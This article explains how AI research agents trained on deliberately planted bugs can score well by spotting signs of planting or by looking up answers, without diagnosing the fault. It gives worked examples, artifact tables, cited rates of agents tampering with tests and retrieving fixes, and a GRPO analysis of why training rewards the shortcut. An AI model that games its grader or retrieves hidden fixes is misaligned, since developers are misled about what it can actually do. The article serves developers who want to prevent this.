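# How research agents can exploit signs of planting instead of diagnosing planted faults

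## What a planted fault is, and how an agent can find it without diagnosing it

A planted fault is a defect that someone deliberately puts into working code, data or an experiment, with its cause and location recorded in advance. Developers of AI research agents plant thousands of these faults to train and test the agents. A research agent is a large language model that works through a technical project by itself. A program runs the model in a loop, carries out the commands it writes and feeds the results back to it. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent usually repairs software. It inspects the code, proposes a change, runs the tests and revises. An agent investigating why a machine-learning experiment went wrong works in much the same way, with training runs in place of tests.

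An agent can find a planted fault by working out from the program's behaviour what is wrong with it. It can also learn what planted faults tend to look like and search for that. The second method earns full marks on a planted-fault test but may not help at all with *organic faults*, the unintended defects that arise in ordinary work, which are the ones people want repaired.

### The parts of a planted-fault task

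In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) made 6,674 faulty versions of 222 machine-learning repositories (the collections of files that make up software projects). As is usual, the process starts from a *clean repository*, a project that runs and reaches a stable score, and an *injector* plants the faults. An injector can be a person or a simple program that swaps one operator for another. Wu and colleagues use a language-model agent, which explores the repository and makes damaging edits without working from a fixed list of fault types. Automatic checks keep the result only if the program crashes or its score falls by more than three standard deviations of the normal variation between runs (10% where nobody has measured that variation). Because an injector often makes several edits at once, some of them harmless, a further procedure produces an answer key by identifying the harmful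 ones. It undoes edits until the score recovers, then applies each edit alone to the clean code and measures the damage.

The *solver*, the agent under training or test, receives the faulty repository without the clean code and without the answer key. When it stops, a *grader* runs the repaired project in a fresh environment. For a full repair the score must return to at least 99% of the clean score, the program must still pass through the modules that the injector edited, and a language model acting as judge must confirm that each fault is really gone. The *reward* is the number that training tries to raise. In the later stages of their training Wu and colleagues computed it as

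reward = 0.5 × *p* + 0.5 × *j*

where *p* is the share of the lost score that the solver has won back and *j* is the share of the planted faults that the judge counts as fixed.

Developers can train a model on such tasks in two ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they collect examples of good work and train the model to be more likely to produce the same text in the same situation. Wu and colleagues began with 2,724 successful repairs by five other models. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes its own attempts, the grader scores them, and training makes the steps of high-scoring attempts more likely and those of low-scoring attempts less likely. Wu and colleagues let the solver try each faulty repository eight times and compared each attempt with the average of the eight. Under both methods, what the model learns from depends on the final state of the repository. The solver also files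 its own verdict when it finishes, which the system records but does not score.

### Why plant faults at all

The case for planting is older than language-model agents. NIST, the US standards agency, runs an exercise called SATE, in which makers of static analysis tools (programs that search code for weaknesses without running it) run their tools on the same test material. *Bug Injection in SATE VI* (Delaitre, 2019), a set of workshop slides, justifies planting by naming three properties a test set should have: relevance, ground truth and statistical significance. *SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023) defines them. Relevance means that the test set resembles real code. Ground truth means that the testers know the bugs well enough to tell whether a tool found them. Statistical significance requires enough comparable bugs to support a conclusion. Each ready-made source of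 bugs has only two of these properties.

| Source of bugs | Relevance | Ground truth | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production software | Yes | No | Yes, if the code base is large |
| Publicly listed vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | No, too few in any one code base |
| Synthetic test programs | No | Yes | Yes |

Planting many bugs in real software was an attempt to get all three. For Wireshark, a program that analyses network traffic, Delaitre and colleagues collected 49 real vulnerabilities and added 26 of their own. They knew of no existing vulnerabilities in Sakai, a learning platform, and planted 30. Relevance was the weak point. The tools found planted and existing bugs at different rates, which Delaitre and colleagues took as a sign that the planted ones needed to improve.

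Ground truth is even harder to get in machine-learning experiments, because a drop in accuracy seldom points to its cause. *MLToolBench* (2026), a benchmark that gives agents 67 diagnostic tools, shows how much there is to check, including missing values and label balance in the data, consistency of the configuration, the shapes of arrays passing through the model, and trends and plateaus in the training curves. A researcher who changes several of these at once may recover the score without learning which change fixed it. Such a fault is organic, but it is useless as a test case because its cause is still unknown.

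Organic faults with a known cause have another drawback. The cause is known because somebody repaired the fault, and the repair is often public, whereas a newly planted fault has no published repair. SWE-bench and its successors, the standard tests of software repair, consist largely of repaired faults from the code-hosting site GitHub. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that the coding-tool company Cursor audited attempts on one of these tests, SWE-bench Pro. Of the successful attempts by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max, 63% had retrieved the fix instead of deriving it.

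### One fault and two agents

Take a script that trains a classifier to sort pictures into ten equally common classes, numbered 0 to 9. The clean version reaches a validation accuracy of 92%, which is its accuracy on pictures that played no part in training. The injector adds one line to the code that loads the validation labels:

```
val_labels = (val_labels + 1) % 10  # metadata IDs start at 1, so this keeps them aligned; do not remove
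```

The comment is false because the IDs in the metadata file start at 0. Every validation label is now one too high, with 9 wrapping round to 0, so accuracy drops to about 1%.

One agent runs the script and sees 1% accuracy. A model that had learned nothing would still guess right about 10% of the time, so 1% suggests that the model has learned something and that the comparison is off. The agent prints predictions next to labels and finds that in 92 cases out of 100 the label is exactly one above the prediction. Either the training labels were one too low, so the model learned the wrong numbering, or the script raises the validation labels when it loads them. To tell which, the agent bypasses the loading code and scores the same predictions against the labels in the metadata file. Accuracy would stay near 1% if the model had learned the wrong numbering, but it rises to 92%. The agent then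 opens the loading code, finds the extra line that raises the labels, and deletes it.

Another agent searches the source files for comments justifying the code beside them and never looks at a prediction. Only one line in this script has such a comment. The agent deletes that line, reruns the script, sees 92% and stops.

Both agents end up with the same file. It recovers all the lost accuracy, so *p* is 1, and it no longer contains the only planted fault, so *j* is 1. Both agents earn a reward of 1.

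Now suppose nobody planted the fault, and the same symptom appears because a colleague re-exported the validation metadata with IDs that start at 1. The agent that compares predictions with labels sees the same offset of one. This time its experiment leaves accuracy near 1%, so it checks how the training and validation data were numbered. The agent that searches for comments finds no clue, because nobody has changed the code.

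This example combines features of real planted faults. The injector that Wu and colleagues used often wrote comments to justify its edits, and its crudest faults relied on invented claims about the dataset or a software library. One of its faults was an off-by-one error in label indexing. That fault was harder to detect than the one in this example, because a solver that watched only the validation score would have seen it stay at 0.953 while the score on the hidden test data fell to 0.017.

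### Planting artifacts and shortcut learning

The defensive comment is a *planting artifact*, a feature that accompanies planted faults because of how the injector makes them and not because of what is wrong. If the comment were deleted, the labels would still be off by one. An agent can also find planted faults using the injector's writing style, the files it tends to choose and the kinds of error it repeats. *Diagnosis* means finding a fault's cause from evidence about how the system behaves, by a method that would also work on organic faults.

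Relying on such features is an example of *shortcut learning*. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. For example, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then guess fairly well from that hospital's pneumonia rate. In another example, rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, although they seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which rats see poorly.

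Ordinary testing does not expose a shortcut. Developers usually hold back some of their data at random and test on that, so the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the intended rule and the shortcut both pass such a test, and that only data which differ systematically from the training data can separate them. An agent that has learned to look for defensive comments will do just as well on a thousand new faults, provided that the same injector wrote them. (Why reward training should pick up the comment in the first place is a question of probabilities, which needs an argument of its own.)

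Planting does not have to leave signs that a reader would notice. *WitnessGym* (2026), a system that plants bugs in real projects and asks agents to write a test exposing them, includes blinded comparisons in which the planted patches were hard to tell from historical bugs. But a comparison of patches can miss a regularity that shows only across thousands of them, and Geirhos and colleagues cite image classifiers that rely on patterns almost invisible to the human eye.

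### Tampering with the grader and looking up the answer

Two other ways of scoring without diagnosis are often also called "reward hacking", but they are distinct from the shortcut. An agent tampers with the grader when it changes the tests or the scoring program so that a broken project passes. In the label example, it could overwrite the function that computes accuracy. An agent looks up the answer when it obtains the stored repair, for example from a copy of the clean repository or the project's version history.

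In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) counted both kinds of behaviour in the attempts one of its models made at software-repair tasks during training. The model succeeded in 60% of attempts overall.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Success rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47% |
| Tampering with the evaluation program | 8.3% | 41% |
| Retrieving a stored solution | 4.3% | 72% |
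| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 62% |

In the environment, which the team had already hardened, tampering was weakly associated with fewer successes and lookup with more. These associations do not show that lookup caused the extra successes. But both behaviours leave traces in the record of the agent's actions, which shows that it edited or opened a file it should not have. Developers can lock the files and watch for the behaviour. After the Qwen Team added a monitor of agents' actions and a filter for badly specified tasks, the rate at which agents resolved tasks through such hacks fell from 28.57% to 0.56%. Wu and colleagues remove answer-key files before the solver starts and give it read-only access to the dataset.

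None of these measures stops the agent that searches for comments, because it opened a source file it was supposed to read and deleted a line that was wrong. The repair is genuine and would satisfy anyone who only wanted this script fixed. But it misleads a developer who takes the score as evidence that the agent can find out why experiments fail.

### Why speed alone proves nothing

Evidence from software repair suggests that agents can often fix real bugs without running any code, so an agent that goes straight to the faulty line without an experiment has not necessarily relied on signs of planting. Lin and colleagues gave agents 200 real bugs from SWE-bench and, in one condition, told them not to run the project's code and left out the software it needs to run. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, repaired 63% of the bugs under this restriction and 64% without it. Across the two commercial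 agents tested, the gap was 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The models might have remembered some of these public bugs, so Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison with an older open model whose training data ended before the release of one of the two bug sets. It solved 10% either way. Each task did include a written description of the problem, which gave the agents some evidence of how the software behaved.

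*Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) shows most clearly what honest reading looks like. Ugare and Chandra had agents state premises, trace the path that execution would take and give evidence for every claim, all without running the repository's code. In one case the agent had to judge whether two patches to Django, a web framework, would behave alike. One patch calls `format`, and the agent traced the call to a function defined in the same file, which expects a date and crashes when the patch passes it a number. A quick reader could assume that the call goes to Python's built-in `format` and conclude that the patches match, since that function would produce the same two-digit year as the other patch. On Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, agents using this method located the faulty lines within five guesses more often than with unstructured reasoning, by 5 to 12 percentage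 points.

Such a reader could solve the label example in two steps and might even start from the suspicious comment. It would then open the metadata file, see that the IDs start at 0, and conclude that the added line makes every label wrong. Its record might be hardly longer than the record of the agent that deletes the line on sight.

Changing the task distinguishes the two agents better than timing them does. Suppose the comment is removed from the faulty line and a similar one is added to a *sham edit*, a change by the same injector that matches a planted fault in size and style but breaks nothing. The agent that checks the labels against the metadata still finds the shift, while the agent that looks for comments deletes the harmless line and accuracy stays at 1%.

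## What each step of planting leaves behind

The defensive comment in the label example came from writing the faulty line. Every other step in making a planted-fault task can also leave an artifact, from choosing which function to break to copying the finished project into the solver's container, the isolated environment where it works. Classifying artifacts by the step that creates them is practical because a developer can usually remove them at that step. Whether an agent learns to use a particular artifact depends on its training.

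### Choosing the site

An injector needs to plant a fault where a program can check its effect, and the natural choice is code that the tests run. *WitnessGym* adds a logging call at the start of each function, runs one test, and has the injector plant its bug in a function that the test reached. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that planted 50,137 bugs in 128 Python projects as training tasks for software-repair agents. The system considers every function and class outside the test folders, but most of its automatic edits skip functions that only read or set a value, and some also skip long ones.

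When the injector is a language model, length also matters because the file has to fit into its input. In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an injector on 13,407 real bug fixes in reverse, so it learned to turn correct code into faulty code. They dropped every example longer than 64,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads).

Suppose a project has 400 functions, the tests run 120 of them, and 60 of those are neither trivial nor very long. A solver that has learned the injector's preferences starts with those 60 candidates before reading anything about the problem. Reading the functions that a failing test runs is sound diagnosis, but relying on the pattern that faults never lie outside those 60 exploits an artifact of planting.

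In a machine-learning project, injectors favour the training script and the modules it loads. Suppose a preprocessing script normalised the images once and saved the result. An injector that starts from the saved images will never plant a fault in that script. A solver can then learn not to open the script, even though a colleague's mistake could easily be in it.

### Making the change

Yang and colleagues make bugs in five ways, and each may leave its own signature.

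| Method | How it makes a bug | Tasks | Median lines edited | Signature it may leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural change | A program applies a fixed edit to a function or class | 15,641 | 5 | One of 13 known edits |
| Function modification | A model receives working code and puts a bug in it | 17,887 | 3 | A small edit of a kind the model favours |
| Function rewriting | A model sees a function's header and description and writes the body again | 4,173 | 24 | A whole function in the model's style |
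| Pull-request inversion | A model undoes a real past change to the project | 2,344 | 14 | References to code that is no longer there |
| Combination | A program merges bugs that have already passed the checks | 10,092 | 11 | Several faults in one file or folder |

The procedural method works on the syntax tree, a representation of the code's grammatical structure. Its 13 edits include removing a loop, adding or subtracting 1 from a constant, swapping the two sides of an operator, and exchanging the two branches of an if/else statement. The last of these could produce the following function, which sets the learning rate (the size of each training step):

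```
def learning_rate(step, warmup, peak):
    if step < warmup:
        return peak
    else:
        return peak * step / warmup
```

The rate should climb to its peak during the warm-up and then stay there. Here it starts at the peak and, once the warm-up ends, grows without limit. An agent could diagnose the fault by plotting the rate and seeing that the curve is wrong. But an agent that knows the 13 edits could simply exchange the branches of every if/else statement in turn until the tests pass, without knowing what a warm-up is. (LAVA, an early injector for C programs, marked its faults even more plainly, with a comparison to a fixed number in front of each.)

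Regenerating code from a syntax tree can leave another sign. Python's standard `ast` library builds trees without comments or spacing. If an injector writes a function back from such a tree, the function loses its comments and takes on a uniform layout, while the functions around it keep their original comments and layout.

When a model makes the change, the signs come from its habits. Yang and colleagues found that models tend to add a comment pointing out the bug unless told not to, so their prompt forbids such comments. That ban would not cover the comments in *BuggyMLE*, which defended the faulty line. A new variable's name can also give the edit away, as `adjusted_label_index` would in a project that uses names like `y` and `i`. In one version of Chen and colleagues' injector, one model describes the change and a second, told that it is an ordinary edit, writes the code. The second model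 therefore has no reason to add a comment defending the bug.

Models also repeat themselves. Yang and colleagues' prompt for function modification draws on nine suggestions, such as an off-by-one error or a silently ignored exception, and shows the model three of them at random each time. Chen and colleagues tested how much variety this kind of prompting yields. They used the method with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash to generate 200 candidate bugs for each of 50 files. Among the usable results, 61.74% were distinct edits. They measured the variety of bug types in a file by entropy,

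*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the share of the file's usable bugs that belong to type *k*. The average was 1.22 bits, about the variety of 2.3 equally common types. The injector trained on reversed fixes did better, with 88.27% distinct edits and 2.06 bits, or about 4.2 equally common types. Its edits still differed from real ones in size, averaging 18.8 lines against 14.3 for the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of SWE-bench.

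The planting method affects which types of bug are most common. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) sorted bugs from several sources by type. Those from SWE-smith tended to be errors in logic and conditions. When the researchers instructed an agent to introduce bugs, most of the results were errors in bookkeeping or caching, or functions that altered their own inputs. A solver trained on one of these sets would start by looking for the wrong types of bug in the other. Sonwane and colleagues also had an agent add new features and kept the cases where it broke a test by accident. These bugs were spread more evenly across types, but the changes that introduced them were conspicuous, modifying 4.2 files on average against 1.2 for SWE-smith.

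Function rewriting also produces bugs without asking for them, because the model tries to write a correct function and sometimes fails. Chen and colleagues had three software engineers compare planted bugs with real ones and choose which they would be more likely to meet at work. The engineers chose the planted bug in 51.8% of comparisons for the best version of function rewriting, and substantially less often for function modification. Chen and colleagues suggest that a failed rewrite resembles an ordinary programming mistake, whereas a deliberate edit often has little connection with how defects arise. Even when the bug is convincing, the function can still have a recognisable style, because the model wrote all of it.

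Pull-request inversion undoes a real change that the project's maintainers accepted. Automatic reversal usually fails because later edits have moved the code, so Yang and colleagues have a model rewrite each affected file. As a check, they tried to recreate 100 SWE-bench tasks from Django and succeeded with 92, of which 84 broke exactly the same tests as the originals. The faults are therefore close to organic ones. But the rest of the project dates from after the change, and newer code or documentation may still refer to what was removed. A solver could search for such references without working out what the program does wrong.

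Attempts to disguise a fault can create new regularities. After planting a bug, *WitnessGym* has a model restructure the code around it in up to ten steps, so that it looks less like the public example it is based on. The two most common steps, adding a helper function and routing a call through one, occur 2,054 times in 1,300 cases. Clusters of small functions that only pass values along could therefore become a sign of planting. In blinded comparisons, two language models picked the historical patch as more realistic than the planted one only 51.6% and 52.1% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The figures rose to 92% and 84.5% when the researchers added cruder signs (pointless helpers, redundant wrappers or unnatural comments) to some of the planted patches. Neither model received feedback on its choices, however, whereas a solver in training receives a reward after every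 attempt and so might learn to spot subtler signs.

Damage to data can be just as repetitive. Suppose an injector always shuffles one column of a table, using random seed 42. The column keeps its average and range but is no longer related to any other column. A solver can learn to look for the one unrelated column. It can even restore the original order, because the seed and the number of rows determine the shuffle. Neither trick would help if a colleague had joined two files on the wrong key and misaligned ten columns together, since those ten would still be related to one another.

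### The injector's instructions

The rules that keep an injector from making useless bugs also limit where its faults can be. The prompt in *WitnessGym* restricts the injector to production code, the code that users run. The injector may not edit tests, build files, lists of required libraries, configuration, or the settings for automated test runs, and it may not change public or protected signatures, the names and arguments through which other code calls a function. The edit must also be small and match the project's style.

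The injector may not edit the tests, because it might then produce a failure without putting any bug in the program. It may not change signatures, because that might stop the project from compiling. Yang and colleagues' prompt adds a rule against changing the documentation significantly. Over thousands of tasks, a solver can learn such rules from where the faults turn up.

| Rule for the injector | What a solver can learn | Organic fault it could then miss |
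|---|---|---|
| Leave the tests alone | Test files are always correct | A test that expects an outdated value |
| Leave build and configuration files alone | Library versions and settings are always correct | An upgraded library with a different default |
| Keep public signatures | Argument names and order are always correct | A function defined with two arguments the wrong way round |
| Keep the documentation | The description always states the intended behaviour | A description that nobody updated |

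One *WitnessGym* case shows how far instructions can narrow a task. The prompt, for a Java framework called Dubbo that lets programs call one another over a network, specifies an inverted guard (a condition that lets the wrong cases through) and requires an if/else block whose condition depends on a status flag or the size of a collection. The chosen test runs 91 methods, but only six are suggested for the edit, all in `URLParam.java`. The injector picked another method in that file and reversed a check on whether a table of parameters was empty, so the method returned nothing exactly when the table had entries.

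Inverted guards make up 688 of the 1,300 cases because the researchers used this type for their controlled comparisons. In a fault-finding test with the same mix, a solver that always answered "inverted guard" would name the right type 53% of the time. That guess doesn't help in *WitnessGym* itself, where the agent is given the bug's type and location and has to write a test that exposes it. It becomes a problem when a developer reuses such a prompt to make tasks in which the solver must find the fault.

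### Acceptance checks

Before a planted fault becomes a task, the developer checks that it has an effect. In *WitnessGym*, the injector must have changed production code, the change must have the form of the requested bug type, and the chosen test must pass on the clean project and expose the bug in the modified one. About 63% of candidates pass these checks. The researchers exclude tests whose results depend on timing and bugs whose effects are hard to observe reliably, such as those that only slow the program down.

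Keeping only the edits that break a test changes the mix of faults. Yang and colleagues swapped the branches of an if/else statement in 4,695 candidates, and 2,321 of them broke a test. They shuffled the order of methods in a class in 2,504 candidates, and only 47 of them broke a test. An injector may try many kinds of edit, but the solver is given mainly those that existing tests detect.

Organic faults often reach users because no existing test detects them. Yang and colleagues compared 267 bugs planted in Flask, a web framework, with the 11 real Flask bugs in SWE-bench. The planted bugs together broke 422 of 474 tests (89%), while the real ones broke 15 of 207 (7%). The gap is partly due to the larger number of planted bugs. But Yang and colleagues also note that developers add most tests along with working code and rarely accept a change that breaks them, so many tests never fail because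 of a real bug. In the researchers' own tasks, the failing tests are in the project from the start, where the solver can run them.

*SWE-Hub* (Qianfan Team, Baidu, 2026) describes a system that produces software tasks in many languages. It suggests that existing tests may be least able to confirm the subtlest faults, a problem it calls the "Verification Coverage Paradox." When a plausible fault makes no existing test fail, the paper proposes writing a new test that fails on the faulty version and passes on the clean one.

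Checks on a score have the same effect. *BuggyMLE*'s threshold, for instance, keeps only faults that cause a crash or a large drop in score. A filter that requires a lower score discards any fault that raises it, such as test pictures in the training data, which make a model look better than it is. Training on the surviving tasks therefore gives a solver no incentive to check whether a good result is wrong.

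The checks also ensure that every task contains a fault. Suppose a researcher asks why a new training method scores 0.3 points below the old one. The code may be correct and the method may not help, or the gap may be normal variation between runs. An agent trained on thousands of broken projects and no sound ones has never earned a reward for reporting that the code is correct. It has learned that there is always something to repair, so it may change correct code. If training also included projects with only a sham edit, which breaks nothing, the agent could no longer assume that every project has a fault.

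### Writing the problem description

Most software-repair tasks come with a report of the problem, and a model usually writes it. Yang and colleagues give the model the diff (the line-by-line record of what the injector changed), the code of one failing test and the output of the test run. They ask for a report in the style of GitHub, including code that reproduces the problem. A writer that has seen the diff knows the cause and can let it slip. For the label example, it might write:

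> Validation accuracy has dropped to 1%. The label-loading code seems to add 1 to every ID, although the IDs start at 0.

A solver can act on this without running anything. A user who had only seen the symptom would write something more like this:

> Validation accuracy has dropped to 1%. I expected about 92%. The training loss looks normal. To reproduce, run the evaluation script on the standard validation set.

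Yang and colleagues also tried fixed templates, some of which name the type of bug and the files and functions that contain it. They did not check their generated reports for leaked solutions, and they say the tasks are unsuitable for evaluation in their current form. Leaks also matter in training, because the solver can earn its reward by following the hint.

The Qianfan Team designs its bug reports to describe a fault's symptoms without revealing its cause. One agent plants the fault, and after the tests confirm it, a second agent writes the report from the patch and the evidence of failure. The second agent picks a kind of reporter, such as a user with a brief complaint, a maintainer who lists exact steps, or someone who mostly pastes error messages, then describes the expected and observed behaviour and how to reproduce the problem. Where possible, it adds a minimal example, which the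 system runs to confirm that it works. Finally, a filter rejects any report that names the changed function or file as the cause, proposes a fix or explains the fault in terms of the code.

The filter removes direct statements about the fault, but the writer in *SWE-Hub* still sees the patch and may choose the example that leads most directly to the fault. A simpler approach is to withhold the diff, and Sonwane and colleagues describe generating reports from the output of the failed tests. Even without the diff, an accurate description of the symptom can point to the right place, because, as the Qianfan Team notes, small edits tend to cause failures close to the edited line. The team's fault-planting agent therefore looks for changes that make a different part of the program fail.

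### Packaging the task

A developer who carelessly copies the finished project to the solver can reveal the fault. If the developer unpacks a project on Monday and the injector edits one file on Tuesday, that file's later date is a planting artifact, and a list of files sorted by date puts the faulty one first. Labels can also reveal the type of fault. SWE-smith task identifiers usually include the method that made the bug, so a developer who uses one as a folder name tells the solver what to look for.

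Other leftovers contain the clean code, and an agent that retrieves it is looking up the answer. Python, for example, stores a compiled copy of each module that a program imports. If the injector ran the clean project to measure its normal score, the compiled copy of the original module may remain. An agent could recover the original constants from that copy if it looked before running the project, since Python replaces the copy when it runs the changed source.

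Version history is an even easier source. Yang and colleagues apply each bug to a copy of the project and store it on a separate branch in Git, the standard version-control program. If the solver's container includes that branch and the commit (saved version) before it, `git diff HEAD~1` prints the whole fault. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, warn that different ways of copying a project expose different amounts of history, and that a later commit may contain the official repair. They also saw agents search the web for a problem's issue number and retrieve the fix word for word.

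In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents look for answers in this way. They ran three open models on 300 real software problems from SWE-bench Multilingual, in containers from which they had already deleted future commits. The same three models then read the full record of each attempt and voted on whether the agent had sought an outside solution. Human reviewers of a sample agreed with the vote 87.8% of the time.

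With network access and ordinary instructions, the agents looked for an existing solution in 61% to 90% of attempts, depending on the model. In 36% to 72% of all attempts, they found something useful and passed the tests. Without network access, they looked almost as often, but the rate of success with outside help fell to between 15% and 26%. They could still rely on their memory of the public code or search the disk for package caches and newer copies of the project.

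The agents tried lookup about as often on DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks. Chen and colleagues note that the reference solutions for these tasks never entered the public projects. Without those solutions to find, the agents kept trying, but lookup contributed to success in at most 8% of attempts. An explicit instruction to work independently did discourage them, reducing attempts to 9–14% on SWE-bench Multilingual and 1–10% on DeepSWE.

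Planted faults need stricter packaging than these tests had. Ludwig and colleagues let agents read the starting commit and everything before it, which is reasonable for organic faults because the repair usually comes later. With a planted fault, the commit just before the starting point may be the clean project. The clean file is also public if the injector started from a public project, even though nobody has published a repair for the new fault. An agent that downloads the released package, or finds a copy already installed in the container, can locate the fault by comparing the clean file with the altered one.

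Most of the cheapest repairs change the production process and do not require a new injector.

| Step | Artifact | How it shows | Cheapest repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the site | Faults only in tested, fairly short code on the main path | No fault in long files, untested functions or preprocessing | Draw some sites at random from the whole project and write tests for them |
| Making the change | Recurring edits, comments, names and random seeds | Near-identical patches and a few dominant fault types | Delete duplicates, limit each type, remove comments throughout the project and vary the seeds |
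| Instructing the injector | Places where faults never occur | No fault in tests, settings, signatures or documentation | Lift a different ban for each batch of tasks |
| Acceptance checks | Always a fault, always with the same kind of effect | Every task has a failing test or a lower score | Add projects without a fault and reward the solver for leaving them alone |
| Writing the description | A report that reveals the cause or place | Function names or explanations from the diff appear in the report | Write the report from the failure output alone |
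| Packaging | Revealing dates and labels, and clean code left within reach (answer lookup) | The faulty file is the newest, or a search of the container finds the original line | Copy the files without history, reset their dates, delete caches and spare copies, and block the network |

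## Why rewarding correct answers teaches the agent these signs

A sign of planting can help an agent even if it rarely identifies the fault outright, because it shortens the search. When some attempts use the sign and others diagnose the fault, rewarding correct answers makes the more successful approach more common.

### How much a cue narrows the search

Suppose a project has 400 sites where an injector could have planted a fault, and exactly one of them is faulty. Suppose also that a *cue*, meaning a planting artifact that the solver can see at a site, appears on 60% of planted edits and on 1% of clean sites. The defensive comment in the label example could be such a cue. (These figures, and those in the other worked examples below, are illustrative.)

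The cue's *likelihood ratio* is its frequency on faulty sites divided by its frequency on clean ones, here 0.60 / 0.01 = 60. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio:

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × likelihood ratio

Before the solver looks at a site, the odds that it is the faulty one are 1 to 399. If the site has the cue, the odds become 60 to 399, a probability of about 13%. A second, independent cue of the same strength multiplies the odds by 60 again, so without running anything the solver reaches odds of 3,600 to 399, a probability of about 90%.

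A second cue adds a full factor of 60 only if it is independent of the first. If the same model writes wordy comments and wordy variable names, the two tend to occur together, and the second adds less. Strong combinations are also less common than single cues, since only 36% of planted faults would carry both.

Even a 13% chance that a site with the cue is the faulty one helps a solver that can test its guesses. About four clean sites in the project have the cue by chance. In the 60% of projects where the faulty site also has it, a solver that tries the sites with the cue first finds the fault on about the third try on average. Trying sites in random order would take about 200 tries.

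The advantage disappears on organic faults. No injector wrote the faulty line, so the cue is about as common there as on clean lines, and its likelihood ratio is about 1. A site with the cue then has a 1 in 400 (0.25%) chance of being the faulty one, and a second cue doesn't help. Features used in sound diagnosis, such as being in code that a failing test runs, keep a high ratio on organic faults.

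### How training selects the habit

Wu and colleagues compared each attempt at a repair with the average of its group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a common method that works this way, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In the simplest version, an attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training reinforces attempts with a positive advantage and discourages those with a negative one. As *OR Else* (2026) describes, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token of an attempt, so it does not single out the step that found the fault.

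For example, an agent might make eight attempts at one planted fault, with a reward of 1 for a repair and 0 otherwise. In three attempts it follows the cue, and all three succeed. In the other five it runs experiments, and two succeed. The average reward is 5/8 = 0.625.

| Method | Attempts | Successes | Advantage of each attempt | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the cue | 3 | 3 | +0.375 | +0.375 |
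| Experiment | 5 | 2 | +0.375 for two, −0.625 for three | −0.225 |

The two successful diagnoses gain as much as the cue-following attempts. But experimenting loses on average, so training shifts the solver towards looking for the cue.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive the general rule for a choice between a sure payment and a risky one. If *k* of *n* attempts follow a cue that always works, and experiments succeed at rate *p*, the expected advantages are

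cue-following: (*n* − *k*)/*n* × (1 − *p*)
experimenting: −*k*/*n* × (1 − *p*)

With *n* = 8, *k* = 3 and *p* = 0.4, these give the figures in the table.

The paper's own experiments included Python functions, half of them with a planted fault. The model could call a function correct for a guaranteed reward, or call it buggy and earn a larger reward if it supplied an input that exposed the bug. Bluffing that a faulty function is correct poses the same trade-off as following a cue, although following a cue does repair the program. When the guaranteed reward was worth more than an honest attempt, honest attempts became rarer. They recovered only if practice raised their success rate before they disappeared, which is the race in the paper's title. On a logic task where an honest attempt was initially worth 95% of the guaranteed reward, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% in four runs, then recovered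 to between 68% and 85%. When an honest attempt was initially worth 80%, honesty collapsed in all three runs.

Diagnosis is in a worse position in the example with eight attempts. The cue never fails there and both methods earn the same reward, so even perfect diagnosis could only match following the cue. As more attempts follow the cue, fewer groups also include an experiment for comparison. Once 95% of attempts follow it, about two-thirds of groups contain no experiment. If all eight attempts succeed, every advantage is zero, so the reward does not push the solver back toward diagnosis.

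Most cues are less dependable than that. If a cue is present on 60% of faults, a solver does best by looking for it first and experimenting when it is absent. If experiments succeed 40% of the time, this repairs 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 76% of faults. The solver still diagnoses some faults, so a developer who reads a few of its records could easily miss that it looks for the cue first.

### Turn limits and the cost of experiments

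Developers usually limit the number of turns per attempt, and diagnosing a fault takes more turns than looking for signs that it was planted. Suppose the attempts that run experiments would repair 80% of faults with enough turns, but half of these attempts run out. Their success rate falls to 40%, the figure in the example, and training treats the interrupted diagnoses as failures.

*Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) shows how often a tight limit on tool calls can stop an agent before it finishes. Its agent searched a large database to answer 258 questions. With 10 tool calls allowed per question, it ran out on 118 questions and answered 63.6% of all questions correctly. With 30 calls, it ran out on 11, and accuracy rose sharply.

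Penalising experiments can favour following the cue even when every attempt succeeds. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, minus 0.02 for each run of the program. Following the cue takes one run and earns 0.98, while diagnosis takes ten and earns 0.80. In a group with three cue-following attempts and five diagnoses, each cue-following attempt has an advantage of +0.11 and each diagnosis −0.07.

The standard GRPO formula, given in *Part I* (2025), also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The rewards here hardly vary, so the division raises these small advantages to +1.29 and −0.77. In the earlier example, where most experiments failed, the same division gives only +0.77 and −0.46. A small penalty for computing time can therefore push the solver towards the cue more strongly than a large difference in success does.

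Mentioning a price in the prompt can also change an agent's behaviour, without any training. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), an agent that was told the price of its tool calls answered almost every question, regardless of the evidence it had found.

### When the shortcut should win

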